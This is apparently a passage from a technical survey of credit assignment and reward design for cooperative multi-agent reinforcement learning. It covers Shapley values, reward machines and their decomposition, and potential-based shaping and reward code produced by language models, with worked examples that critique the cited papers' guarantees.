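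Garrido-Merchán compares the Shapley value with difference rewards in a team of three. The first two agents each produce 4 when working alone, and the third produces 1. The first two together produce 11, either of them with the third produces 8, and all three produce 14. The third agent adds 1 if it joins first, 4 if second and 3 if last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is 8/3, or about 2.67. The other two receive about 5.67 each, and the credits sum to 14. The difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15 because each agent receives full credit for gains that also require its teammates.

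The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of these properties: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable agents receive equal credit, an agent that never changes the total receives nothing, and the credit for two tasks together is the sum of the credits for each. Because of the first property, a team-sum learner given Shapley credits maximizes the task reward G, up to a constant for the default. Difference rewards can lead it away from G.

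However, the Shapley value is not aligned in general. The agent that left its private resource worth 0.4 for half of a shared one raised its Shapley credit but lowered G. Calculating the value exactly also requires an agent's contribution to every possible group of teammates, which is 524,288 groups per agent in a team of 20, so practical methods sample some of the orders in which agents could join the team.

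The core instead requires that every subgroup receive at least what it could earn by itself. Suppose two agents each hold a left glove and a third holds a right glove. A left-right pair is worth 1, and a single glove is worth nothing. The only division in the core gives everything to the third agent. If one left-glove holder received anything, the other two agents would together receive less than the 1 they could earn on their own. The Shapley value gives the left-glove holders 1/6 each and the third agent 2/3.

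The core division would be a poor training signal here, because the left-glove holders would receive nothing for bringing gloves that the team needs. It becomes relevant when the agents have separate owners who can withdraw them. Even then, a stable division may not exist. If any two of three agents can earn 1 and all three together also earn 1, a stable division must give every pair at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the credits would have to total at least 1.5, but the team has only 1 to divide.

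## Reward machines: splitting a team task into local tasks

Difference rewards and the Shapley value divide a team's score after the agents have earned it. A designer can instead divide the task beforehand and reward each agent for finishing its own part. But the team can still fail even if every agent finishes its part. Reward machines describe the task precisely enough for a program to check whether this can happen.

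A reward machine is a finite-state machine consisting of:

- a finite set of states U, which are the stages of the task, including an initial state and a set F of final states
- a set of events Σ, such as "yellow button pressed"
- a transition function δ(u, e), which gives the next state when event e occurs in state u
- an output function σ(u, u′), which gives the reward for moving from state u to state u′

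A separate labelling function connects the machine to the environment. It takes the states of the environment and the machine and returns the events that are occurring. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021) use machines that give a reward of 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise.

### Three agents and three buttons

In the paper's main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a red region blocks its way. A yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Pressing a button opens the region of the same colour. Agent 1 can press the yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach the green one. Pressing the green button lets agent 3 join agent 2 at the red button, which works only if two agents stand on it at once. The team's machine has eight states. The last three columns show these stages as far as each agent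 can tell them apart.

| State | What has happened | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | start | start | start |
| 1 | Yellow pressed | yellow pressed | yellow pressed | start |
| 2 | Green pressed | yellow pressed | green pressed | green pressed |
| 3 | Agent 2 on red | yellow pressed | on red | green pressed |
| 4 | Agent 3 on red | yellow pressed | green pressed | on red |
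| 5 | Both on red | yellow pressed | on red | on red |
| 6 | Red pressed | red pressed | done | done |
| 7 | Agent 1 at goal | done | done | done |

States 2 to 5 form a diamond, because agents 2 and 3 can step onto the red button in either order and can step off again. An event that doesn't fit the current stage causes no transition.

The machine's state records the agent's progress through the task. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. Arriving at the blue object earns 1 if the agent has already reached the other two in order, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on history, whereas Q-learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Adding the machine's state u to the environment's state s makes the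 reward Markovian, because u records which subgoals the agent has completed.

A learner can then keep one table of Q-values for each machine state. It can update every table after each step, because the machine determines what reward the same step would have earned at any other stage. For a single agent using tables, this method converges to an optimal policy. But treating a whole team as one agent quickly becomes impractical. Neary and colleagues estimate that the tables for three agents on a 10-by-10 grid would need about two billion values.

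### Projecting the machine and putting it back together

To split the task, the designer gives each agent i a local event set Σᵢ, containing the events it can observe. In the buttons task, agent 1 observes the yellow button, the red button and the goal. The program then builds the agent's local machine, called a projection, in two steps:

1. It merges any two states connected by an event outside Σᵢ, since the agent cannot distinguish them.
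2. If an observable event now leads from one merged state to two different states, it merges those as well, and repeats this until every event has a single outcome.

A merged state counts as final if any of its original states was final. For agent 1, states 1 to 5 merge into one, so its local task is to press yellow, wait for red, and go to the goal.

To check the split, the program runs the local machines side by side as a parallel composition, whose state lists the current state of every local machine. An event moves only the machines of the agents that observe it. A shared event, which more than one agent observes, can occur only if each of those agents' machines has a transition for it. The composition is final when every local machine is final. In the buttons task, the local machines have 4, 5 and 4 states, which gives 80 combinations, but only the eight in the table are reachable.

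The program then tests whether the composition is bisimilar to the team's machine. Two machines are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that:

- the initial states match
- matched states are either both final or both not final
- any event that causes a transition from one of two matched states also causes one from the other, and the resulting states match

The buttons task passes the test because each row of the table matches one team state with one combination of local states. The test takes time roughly proportional to the number of events times the combined size of the two machines. But the composition can be large, since ten local machines with four states each have about a million combinations of states.

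### The decomposition theorem

Write R for the team's machine, R₁ to R_N for the local machines, and Pᵢ(ξ) for the part of an event sequence ξ that agent i observes. Neary and colleagues prove that if R is bisimilar to the composition of R₁ to R_N, then for every event sequence ξ

R(ξ) = 1 if and only if Rᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i

The team has thus completed its task exactly when every agent has completed its local task. Bisimilar machines reach final states on the same event sequences, so R is in a final state exactly when the composition is. By definition, the composition is in a final state exactly when every local machine is.

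The published theorem also includes the claim that otherwise all the local machines output 0. This is too strong, because agents 2 and 3 finish their local tasks once they press the red button, even if agent 1 never reaches the goal.

The theorem also gives bounds on how often the team succeeds. Let V be the probability that the team completes its task under a joint policy, and Vᵢ the probability that agent i completes its local task under the same joint policy. Then

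max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N)

If three agents each succeed in 90% of episodes, the team succeeds in between 70% and 90% of them. The team's rate is 70% if no two agents ever fail in the same episode, 90% if they always fail together, and about 73% if their failures are independent.

The lower bound weakens quickly as the team grows. If ten agents each succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 0. To guarantee 90% for the team, each agent would have to succeed 99% of the time. The bounds also don't account for discounting, so they limit how often the team finishes but not how fast.

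Each Vᵢ is the probability that agent i succeeds while the whole team is acting. A designer who trains an agent alone until it succeeds 90% of the time cannot use 0.9 for Vᵢ, because the agent may do worse among its teammates.

### A task that does not split

*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that fails the test. During a flood, agent 1 must close a leaking pipe (event P) and unlock a door (D), in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to be unlocked, then switches on a generator (G). If agent 2 switches it on before agent 1 has closed the pipe, the team fails permanently. Agent 1 observes P and D, and agent 2 observes D and G.

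In the sequence D, G, P, agent 1 observes D and P and agent 2 observes D and G, so both complete their local tasks. But the team fails because the generator was on while the pipe was still leaking.

The projection for agent 2 causes the problem. Agent 2 can't observe P, so the program merges "door open, pipe leaking" with "door open, pipe closed". G leads to failure from the first state and to success from the second. Since each event must have a single outcome, the program merges failure with success and counts the merged state as final.

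Neary and colleagues suggest letting agents observe more events and testing again. If agent 2 could also observe P, its local machine would be the team's whole machine, and the false success would disappear. This would require more communication, because agent 1 would have to report when it closes the pipe.

### Training the agents apart

Neary and colleagues use the theorem to train each agent alone, with its local machine as the only source of reward. When an agent is where a shared event could occur, the program simulates its teammates' part with a probability of 0.3 per step. For example, an agent alone on the red button waits about three steps on average before the button works. After training, the agents act together. When one detects a shared event, it checks that the others who observe that event have detected it too, and their machines change state only if they all have.

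The tests used 10-by-10 grids where 2% of moves went astray, with ten runs per task. In one task, the agents had to meet at a location and then go to separate goals. With two agents, separate training found a successful policy more than ten times faster than a centralised learner. Hierarchical learners, which choose between subtasks such as "go to the yellow button", did slightly better. With ten agents, only separate training succeeded in the time allowed. In the buttons task, separate training found a policy that finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners' policy.

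Neary and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage. The agents don't have to adapt to teammates that are still learning, and each is rewarded for its own part of the task, so rewards come more often. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

These tasks also suit the method unusually well. The analysis assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own position and action, so agents never get in each other's way. Corazza and colleagues also let movement depend on the agent's local machine state, which covers doors that open after an event. Neither assumption covers a narrow corridor in which two agents block each other. In such a corridor, each agent could succeed every time on its own while the team always fails.

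Separate training can fail even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose two agents must press the same button together, either red or blue. Both agents observe both buttons, so each local machine is identical to the team's machine and the task passes the test. In training, the simulated teammate will meet the agent at either button, so each agent learns to go to the nearer one. If agent 1 starts near red and agent 2 near blue, they will wait at different buttons forever. The theorem still holds, because neither agent completes its local task. This is the equilibrium selection problem, which splitting the task does not solve.

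### When the event labels are wrong

The theorem also assumes that the agents' local labelling functions together output exactly the events that occur, with at most one event per agent per step. In a simulator, a programmer can usually compute the events from the true state, but a robot has to recognise them from camera images.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how recognition errors affect a single agent's performance, using a vision-language model to label images. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. It succeeded 97% of the time with true labels, but only 16% of the time when the model's labels were treated as correct. Tracking a probability for each machine state, instead of committing to one, raised success to 53%. In the other three robot tasks, this method did about as well as using true labels.

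Shared events make the problem worse because they count only if every agent involved detects them. If three agents each detect an event 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three detect it only 86% of the time. An agent can try again if it is waiting on a button, but not if the event was momentary.

### Relaxing the test with knowledge of the environment

In the grid that Corazza and colleagues use for the generator task, a one-way ramp leads from the pipe to the door. Agent 1 cannot go back to the pipe after unlocking the door, so the sequence D, G, P cannot occur. The original test still rejects the split because it considers every conceivable event sequence.

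Corazza and colleagues let an expert supply such facts, for example "P never follows D", in a formal logic. A program converts them into an automaton C that rejects every sequence that contradicts them. The relaxed test adds C to both sides of the comparison:

R ∥ C is bisimilar to (R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N) ∥ C

where ∥ stands for parallel composition. They prove that if the facts are true and a task passes this test, the team succeeds exactly when every agent completes its local task, for every sequence that can occur in the environment. The bounds on team success also carry over. Any task that passes the original test passes the relaxed one.

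The guarantee now depends on the expert being right as well as on the machine. If agent 1 could climb back up the ramp, the task would still pass the relaxed test, but the sequence D, G, P would be possible, and both agents could receive their rewards even though the team failed.

The same kind of knowledge can shorten training. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, it can no longer complete its local task, but its local machine doesn't record this. Corazza and colleagues combine the local machine with the automaton and compute the highest reward still possible from each combined state. When that reward is 0, the program ends the episode.

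In the generator task, agents trained separately with this knowledge needed about a tenth as many steps as a centralised learner, averaged over 50 runs. In a version of the buttons task, the centralised learner had not converged after a million steps. The speedup comes from training the agents separately and ending episodes that can no longer succeed, not from the relaxed test, which only accepts or rejects a split.

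### Agents that receive new tasks each time

In the buttons task, pressing the yellow button is part of agent 1's local task, so an agent that completes its own task also helps its teammates. This is no longer true if the agents receive arbitrary tasks. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a random automaton at the start of every episode, such as "reach token 6, then token 8". Doors between rooms stay open only while someone stands on the matching button, so an agent may have to hold a door open for a teammate even though its own automaton doesn't require it.

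The team's task is defined as completing every agent's automaton, so no bisimilarity test is needed. Each agent observes the whole state and what remains of every agent's automaton. Each receives a team reward of 1 when all the automata are complete. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that including the remaining automata makes the game Markovian, and that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, maximising the discounted team reward maximises the probability that every agent finishes.

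This team reward comes very late, so the method adds potential-based shaping. Agent i's potential is 1 when its own automaton is complete and 0 otherwise, so the agent is rewarded early for finishing its own part. By Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, this shaping preserves the equilibria, including the poor ones.

The potential must be reset to 0 at the end of each episode, because it is still 1 if the agent has completed its automaton. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent has two choices. It can finish its own task for certain while its teammate fails, or it can help its teammate, which gives a 40% chance that both finish and a 60% chance that neither does. Under the team reward, finishing alone is worth 0 and helping is worth 0.4. If the agent keeps its shaping reward, finishing alone is worth 1 and helping is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent stops helping. Resetting the potential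 restores the original values.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested every combination of their design choices over five training runs:

- *Tracking progress:* In the two-agent layouts, agents that had to work out progress from history, using a network with memory, never completed all the tasks in more than half of the episodes.
- *Shaping:* No team learned a good policy without it.
- *Describing the automata:* A pretrained network that converts automata into vectors made little difference with two agents but helped with four. In one four-agent layout, it raised success from 57% to 74%.

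The trained agents learned to hold doors open for each other. In one episode, an agent with no task of its own stood on a button so that its teammate could take a shortcut. But performance dropped on longer tasks. In a two-agent layout, the success rate fell from 82% on automata with up to five states, the training limit, to 52% on automata with up to ten.

### Potentials over machine states

A potential that changes only when the whole local task is complete ignores all earlier progress. Because a reward machine lists the stages in between, a program can give each of them a potential without help from the designer. Parac and colleagues compute the value v of each machine state from the machine alone:

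v(u) = max γ_M (r + v(u′))

The maximum is over all transitions from u, r is the reward for the transition, and final states have value 0. The discount factor γ_M applies once per transition.

For agent 1 in the buttons task, with γ_M = 0.9, the value is 0.73 at the start, 0.81 after the yellow button and 0.9 after the red one. If the learner's discount factor γ is 0.99, pressing the yellow button gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.73, or about 0.07, and each step spent waiting at the start gives about −0.007.

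The shaping guarantee holds with two discount factors because the program uses γ_M only to choose the potentials, while the shaping reward uses the learner's γ. The shaping theorem applies because the state the agent learns from includes the machine's state. It also applies when a teammate's action changes the state of an agent's machine. Final states have potential 0, but the program must also set the potential to 0 when an episode runs out of time.

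In Parac and colleagues' grid tasks, a single agent learned faster with these potentials than with the machine's own rewards. Adding a vision-language model's estimate of how close the agent was to the next event sometimes sped up early learning, but in one task it worsened the final result, which the shaping theorem does not rule out.

### Who writes the machine?

Neary and colleagues assume that the designer supplies both the machine and the local event sets. Earlier methods can learn a machine from a single agent's experience. For teams, Yalcinkaya and colleagues cite work by Sophia Smith and colleagues (2023), who use heuristics to find a decomposition, and by Ameesh Shah and colleagues (2025), who learn the decomposition together with the policies. If a program learns the machine, the decomposition theorem applies to that learned machine, which may differ from the task the designer intended.

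Language models can now write a reward machine from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts the machine and the code that detects its events, a second model reviews the draft, and a person can correct it. With the resulting rewards, a single agent solved three long grid-world tasks on which agents without those rewards made no progress. A single agent also mined a diamond in a Minecraft-like world.

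Several machines needed human help. One didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, the model's events were sensible but its reward values were poor, so the agent grasped an object without moving it to its destination, and a person rescaled the rewards.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that their machines preserve the optimal policy of the original task if no cycle of transitions has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing. They give only a proof sketch, and these conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a machine gives 0.5 for collecting a key and 1 for reaching the goal. One route collects the key and then reaches the goal with probability 0.6, while the other skips the key and reaches the goal with probability 0.8. Both conditions hold,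 but the worse route earns 1.1 on average and the better one earns 0.8. A potential-based reward would avoid this by subtracting the 0.5 at the end.

Their machines also cancel rewards without adjusting for discounting. Picking up a key gives a reward of 0.1 and losing it gives −0.1, so an agent that drops the key one step after picking it up gets a small positive discounted return. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever adds about 0.05, which is small compared with a goal reward of 1 that the agent can reach soon.

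Parac and colleagues compared reward machines written by a language model with machines written by experts. In 114 of 120 runs, the two gave the same rewards for every event sequence, and the other six generated machines were malformed. Because the machines are finite, a program can make this comparison exactly, which is an advantage over rewards written as free-form code. But Parac and colleagues trained their agents on the experts' machines, so the agents' success rates don't show how well the generated machines work in training.

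Both systems train single agents. For a team, a language model could write the team's machine, and a program could then project it and test whether the task splits. The test would detect a bad split but not a wrong description of the task. Suppose the language model omits the rule that switching on the generator before closing the pipe is a failure. The team's machine then requires only that agent 1 closes the pipe and unlocks the door, and that agent 2 switches on the generator after the door opens. This task splits perfectly between the two agents, so the incorrect machine passes the test, while the correct one would fail.

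## Language models as the source of a potential

A language model can describe a whole task wrongly, and the tests for splitting a reward machine won't reveal the mistake. A designer can limit this risk by keeping the task reward, G, and asking the model only how promising each state is. The answers become the potential in potential-based shaping. The preservation theorem holds for any potential over states, so wrong answers leave the team's equilibria unchanged, a guarantee that free-form reward code lacks.

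*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* works this out for a single agent. A language model writes a list of subgoals and then rates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) of state s under subgoal g is this rating times a constant, and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The paper's proof does not cover the step where the subgoal changes. Suppose γ and the constant are both 1, and the agent completes "pick up the key", so the state it reaches is rated 1. The next subgoal is "open the door", and the same state is rated only 0.2 for it. The program has added 1 for this state but subtracts only 0.2 on the next step, so the agent keeps 0.8 for completing the subgoal, even if the subgoal was useless. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation, because the pair (s, g)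 then serves as the state.

The paper also checks the theorem numerically in a three-state task, where four different potentials left the best policy unchanged. But the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of 0, and the program did not set it to 0. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return was therefore 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71 instead of −0.1. Other potentials, such as −5 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, would have exposed the error. Finishing the task would then be worth 0.9 − 4.05 = −3.15, so the agent would do better to stay at the start forever, which is worth −1.

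The training experiment did not use shaping, because the ratings would have required about two language model calls per step. It therefore provides no evidence about how well such a potential works.

### Ranking states from each agent's standpoint

A small network that learns to imitate the language model's judgements removes the need for a call at every step. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, use this approach to give each agent in a team its own reward:

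1. They sample steps from the environment and describe each one in text from one agent's standpoint, labelling that agent "ego" and the others "teammate".
2. A language model judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. If it did, the state after the step ranks above the state before it. Otherwise the order is reversed.
3. A network learns a score σᵢ for agent i's observations that reproduces these rankings.
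4. During training, agent i receives σᵢ(o′) − σᵢ(o) for a step from observation o to o′.

Separate rankings help when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way. A single ranking of the two team states would be ambiguous, but separate rankings can reward the first agent and penalise the second. Agents with the same role can share one network, because the "ego" label identifies the agent being scored.

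The prompts contain a good deal of the designer's knowledge. They describe the goal and the key steps, and in one task they identify the piece of rubble blocking the only path to a victim. The prompts also instruct the language model to assume that the teammate will take the best action. Without this instruction, each agent might keep changing its plan in response to the other's latest move.

To turn rankings into scores, Lin and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that state b ranks above state a is

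1 / (1 + exp(−(σ(b) − σ(a))))

Suppose the language model ranks the same pair several times and ranks b higher in a fraction c of its answers. For that pair alone, the best-fitting score difference is ln(c/(1 − c)). This is 2.2 if the model ranks b higher 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60%, and 0 at 50%. An agent therefore receives little or no reward for a step that the language model judges inconsistently. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) introduced this idea for single agents.

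### Three team tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to unlock a door, and one of them must then reach a target. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims while the other clears the rubble in their way. In Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to push a ball to the left.

The agents learned independently with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Lin and colleagues compared them with agents trained on the team reward using MAPPO, a version of PPO with a shared critic. In the first two tasks, the comparison also included MAPPO with hand-written individual rewards. Two other baselines, QMIX and VDN, learn a value for each agent and combine these into a value for the team.

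- *Two-Switch:* With GPT-4o's rankings, the agents reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than the baselines. With rankings from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, they did not learn a useful policy.
- *Victim-Rubble:* Agents reached the best return within 210,000 steps with each of the three language models tested, whereas MAPPO with the team reward did not get close.
- *Pistonball:* With rankings from either of two Llama models, agents learned the best policy within 18,000 steps, while the baselines failed. GPT-4o had more trouble with the physics of the ball, and its agents learned more slowly.

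Each result averages only three training runs. The comparison also ends early for QMIX and VDN, which improve much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, according to Lin and colleagues. The experiments therefore show faster learning, but not necessarily a better final policy. The advantage also does not depend on a language model, since agents whose scores came from a hand-written ranking rule beat the baselines in all three tasks too. In Victim-Rubble, these agents learned slightly more slowly than agents with GPT-4o's rankings. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to the rule's fixed order of subtasks.

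### Inconsistent answers and wrong answers

Weaker language models worked better when they were asked to rank each pair of states more than once. In Two-Switch, agents learned slowly when a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranked each pair once, but achieved the best return when it ranked each pair twice.

Lin and colleagues also reversed some of the hand-written rule's rankings at random. In Two-Switch, agents failed when they learned from one ranking per pair and the rankings were 70% accurate. With four rankings per pair at the same accuracy, some training runs produced useful policies. When accuracy rose to 80%, agents with four rankings per pair reached the best return.

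Simple arithmetic explains much of the gain. A single ranking with 70% accuracy gets 30% of pairs wrong. With four such independent rankings, the majority is wrong on only 8% of pairs, and another 26% are tied and so produce no reward.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the experiment guaranteed by reversing rankings at random. A language model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer every time. The method then treats that answer as certain and assigns it a large score difference. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) gives a likely example with a single hopping robot. The prompt asked models to compare the robot's speed in two states, and the weaker models' answers encouraged it to move ever faster instead of simply moving forward.

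The scoring network can correct some scattered errors by itself, because it learns from many similar states. In a grid with one locked door, Llama-3 70B ranked 89% of pairs correctly, and the network trained on its answers ranked 97% correctly. Llama-3 8B ranked 54% correctly, barely better than chance, and its network ranked 55% correctly. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

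### Does the theorem cover these rewards?

The rewards that Lin and colleagues call potential-based don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their formula omits the discount factor γ. It also gives 0 to an agent that stands still, even if the agent's score changes because a teammate moved. Suppose an agent's score drops from 5 to 3 while it stands still, and it then moves and brings the score back to 5. It receives 0 and then 2, so its total reward is 2 although its score has not changed overall.

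A larger problem arises if the score differences replace the task reward instead of adding to it. In the single-agent grid worlds, Lin and colleagues trained agents on score differences and a penalty for each step. Leaving discounting aside, the differences add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the agent learns to end in the states the language model rates highest, and a wrong rating can change the best policy. For teams, they don't specify whether the agents also receive the task reward, which the guarantee requires.

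### A potential from pictures of a football match

In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) follow the theorem more closely. They trained all eleven players of a simulated football team, whose only task reward came from goals. A program draws the state of the match as a picture, with coloured dots for the players and lines for each team's formation. CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable vectors, then measures how well the picture matches a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack."

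This similarity is the potential. The shaping reward includes γ, the potential is 0 at the last step, and the program adds half of the shaping reward to the task reward. Halving the shaping reward is equivalent to halving the potential, so the equilibria are unchanged. Every 50 rounds of training, a second vision-language model is given a replay and chooses one of seven sentences for the next 50 rounds.

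Against a strong scripted opponent, the baselines' win rates mostly levelled off after about 15 million steps. Ma and colleagues found that one player would dribble towards the goal while the others gathered at the edge of the pitch. The team with the CLIP potential went on to win more often. Against a weak opponent, it also ended with the highest win rate, but most of the baselines learned faster.

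Ma and colleagues wanted agents to play in line with human common sense as well as win more often. When they kept one sentence throughout training, the team's style followed it. For example, a sentence about attacking led to more shots. The theorem allows a potential to steer learners this way, but it also means that if an unattractive style is an equilibrium, the potential cannot change that. A designer who values coordinated play for its own sake has to include it in the task reward.

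### Changing the potential during training

An operator may want to change what the potential emphasises during a long training run, for instance from speed to safety. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a language model makes such changes. Their potential is a weighted sum of five hand-written features of the state:

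Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₅φ₅(s)

In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. The features measure closeness to landmarks, overall coverage, collisions, spacing and speed. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, reads the operator's instruction and sets each feature's weight between 0 and 5. It cannot add other terms to the reward.

The agents learned with QMIX, using a replay buffer of the last 5,000 episodes. Each stored step keeps its original shaping reward, so the buffer mixes rewards from many sets of weights.

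Suppose γ is 1 and a state has a coverage feature of 0.6. With a coverage weight of 5, the agent receives 3 for entering the state and loses 3 for leaving it. With a weight of 1, it receives and then loses 0.6. The weights change only between episodes, so the shaping still cancels within each episode if the final potential is 0. But QMIX builds its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, which it may have learned from other episodes. If most stored steps into the state use the earlier weight of 5 and most steps out use the later weight of 1, the agent appears to gain 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 by passing through.

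Keddouri and colleagues compared four conditions:

- *No shaping:* The agents receive only the task reward.
- *Naive updates:* The language model sets new weights before every episode. The weights vary because the instruction changes during training and because the model's output is partly random.
- *Freeze schedule:* Training consists of several phases, and the weights change only between phases.
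- *Smoothing:* After each episode, the new weights are 0.2 times the language model's latest answer plus 0.8 times the previous weights.

Each condition had five training runs of 100,000 episodes per task. The table gives the average success rate in percent:

| Condition | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| Naive updates | 15.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
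| Freeze schedule | 84.1 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Smoothing | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

In Simple Spread, the team worked reasonably well without shaping, but naive updates badly hurt its performance, and all five runs ended between 11.7% and 18.0%. Both remedies beat no shaping, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In Level-Based Foraging, success meant collecting at least one item of food that several agents had to lift together. Agents almost never learned to do this without shaping, so even an unstable potential helped a lot. In SMAC 3m, a battle between two groups of three soldiers, the team already won nearly every time without shaping.

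Keddouri and colleagues propose that the effect of changing weights depends on how well the team does without shaping. They present this as a hypothesis, since they tested only one task at each level. Their additional runs with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, complicate it. In Simple Spread, naive updates lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%. In Level-Based Foraging, the unshaped team reached 49.6%, so shaping was not essential there for every learner. (Most of the shaped VDN runs in that task failed to finish.)

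None of the runs kept one set of weights throughout training, so the gains may come from the hand-written features rather than the language model. Keddouri and colleagues expect that fixed weights would also have worked in Level-Based Foraging.

### Does smoothing restore the guarantee?

Smoothing limits the damage but does not restore any guarantee about what the team learns. Keddouri and colleagues prove that smoothing bounds how far the potential can move from one episode to the next, and they call this bound a design principle, not a performance guarantee. The bound does not limit the total change over the 5,000 episodes in the buffer.

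Suppose a weight is 1 and a new instruction raises the language model's answer to 5. The smoothed weight is 1.8 after one episode, 4.6 after ten and 4.95 after twenty. By then the weight is almost 5, but more than 99% of the stored episodes still have rewards computed with the old weight. The freeze schedule has the same problem at the start of each phase. If a phase lasted 20,000 episodes, old rewards would remain in the buffer for the first quarter of it.

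Smoothing is better at filtering out random variation. If the answers vary independently around a steady value, smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the weights to a third of its original value. The freeze schedule removes this variation completely within a phase. Both remedies worked even though they left old rewards in the buffer, so constant variation may have done more harm than occasional revisions, but the experiments don't isolate either cause.

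A test of other smoothing factors also suggests that slower change is not always safer. Keddouri and colleagues ran each factor once in Simple Spread. Success at the end of training was 86.0% with a factor of 0.2, 42.0% with 0.1 and 85.0% with 0.5, even though 0.1 changes the weights most slowly. Single runs can be misleading, but a designer needs to test the factor before relying on it.

A more direct remedy, and one of the options Bahrpeyma describes, is to recalculate both potentials of every stored step. This would be easy here because the features never change. The program could store their five values before and after each step, then apply the current weights whenever it reuses that step. Keddouri and colleagues did not test this remedy. Testing it would also have shown how much of the collapse came from old rewards.

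### What a wrong potential can still cost

In the coordination game, a bad potential kept every pair of agents from the best outcome without changing the equilibria. Potentials from a language model carry the same risk, and the designer may not notice it because each state's score looks reasonable on its own. In Two-Switch, for example, the agents do equally well if the first takes the left switch and the second takes the right, or the reverse. Telling the language model that the teammate will act optimally does not settle which assignment they should choose. If the scores lead both agents to the same switch, they have to resolve the conflict through learning.

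The size of the potential also affects learning. Ma and colleagues multiplied their shaping reward by 0.1, 0.5 and 1 against the strong opponent. All three values preserve the same equilibria, but the team won most often with 0.5 and had a low win rate with 1. They attribute the low win rate to the frequent shaping rewards overwhelming the rare reward for a goal. The shaping rewards cancel over a whole match, but a learner has to estimate this from noisy samples, and a larger potential makes those samples noisier.

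Changing the potential can even ruin a working policy. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained Simple Spread team with a success rate of 80%, fixed the weights to match a new instruction and continued training for 5,000 episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% for each of the three instructions they tried.

The weights stayed constant during this extra training, so continued drift cannot explain the collapse. One possible cause is that a shaped learner's values equal the true values minus the potential, so when the potential changes, the learner must relearn its values in every state. In this task, the margin between action values averaged only 0.027, so small errors during relearning could change which action looks best. Keddouri and colleagues conclude that having a person override the agents while they are running is safer than retraining them with new weights.

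## Language models that write the reward as code

A potential can only rate states. Designers can give a language model more freedom by having it write the whole reward function as a program, which the simulator then runs at every step. Such a program can reward any event the simulator records, such as a cook putting an onion into a pot, and it needs no further calls to the language model during training. But its form does not guarantee that the team's equilibria stay the same.

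### Generate, train, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for most later work. Their system designs rewards for simulated robots in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each candidate and measures it by the task score, such as the success rate.
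3. It writes a summary of how the best candidate's training went, listing the value of each component of the reward at several points.
4. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 revisions of that candidate, and the loop repeats.

The system ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so it could test up to 400 rewards per task. The summary matters because a task score shows how well a reward worked but not which component to change. When the feedback contained only the task score, the average normalised result on one set of robot tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also beat one round of 32, so revising rewards worked better than drawing more samples in a single round.

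The generated rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. Starting the search from a human-written reward gave better results than either the search or the human reward alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

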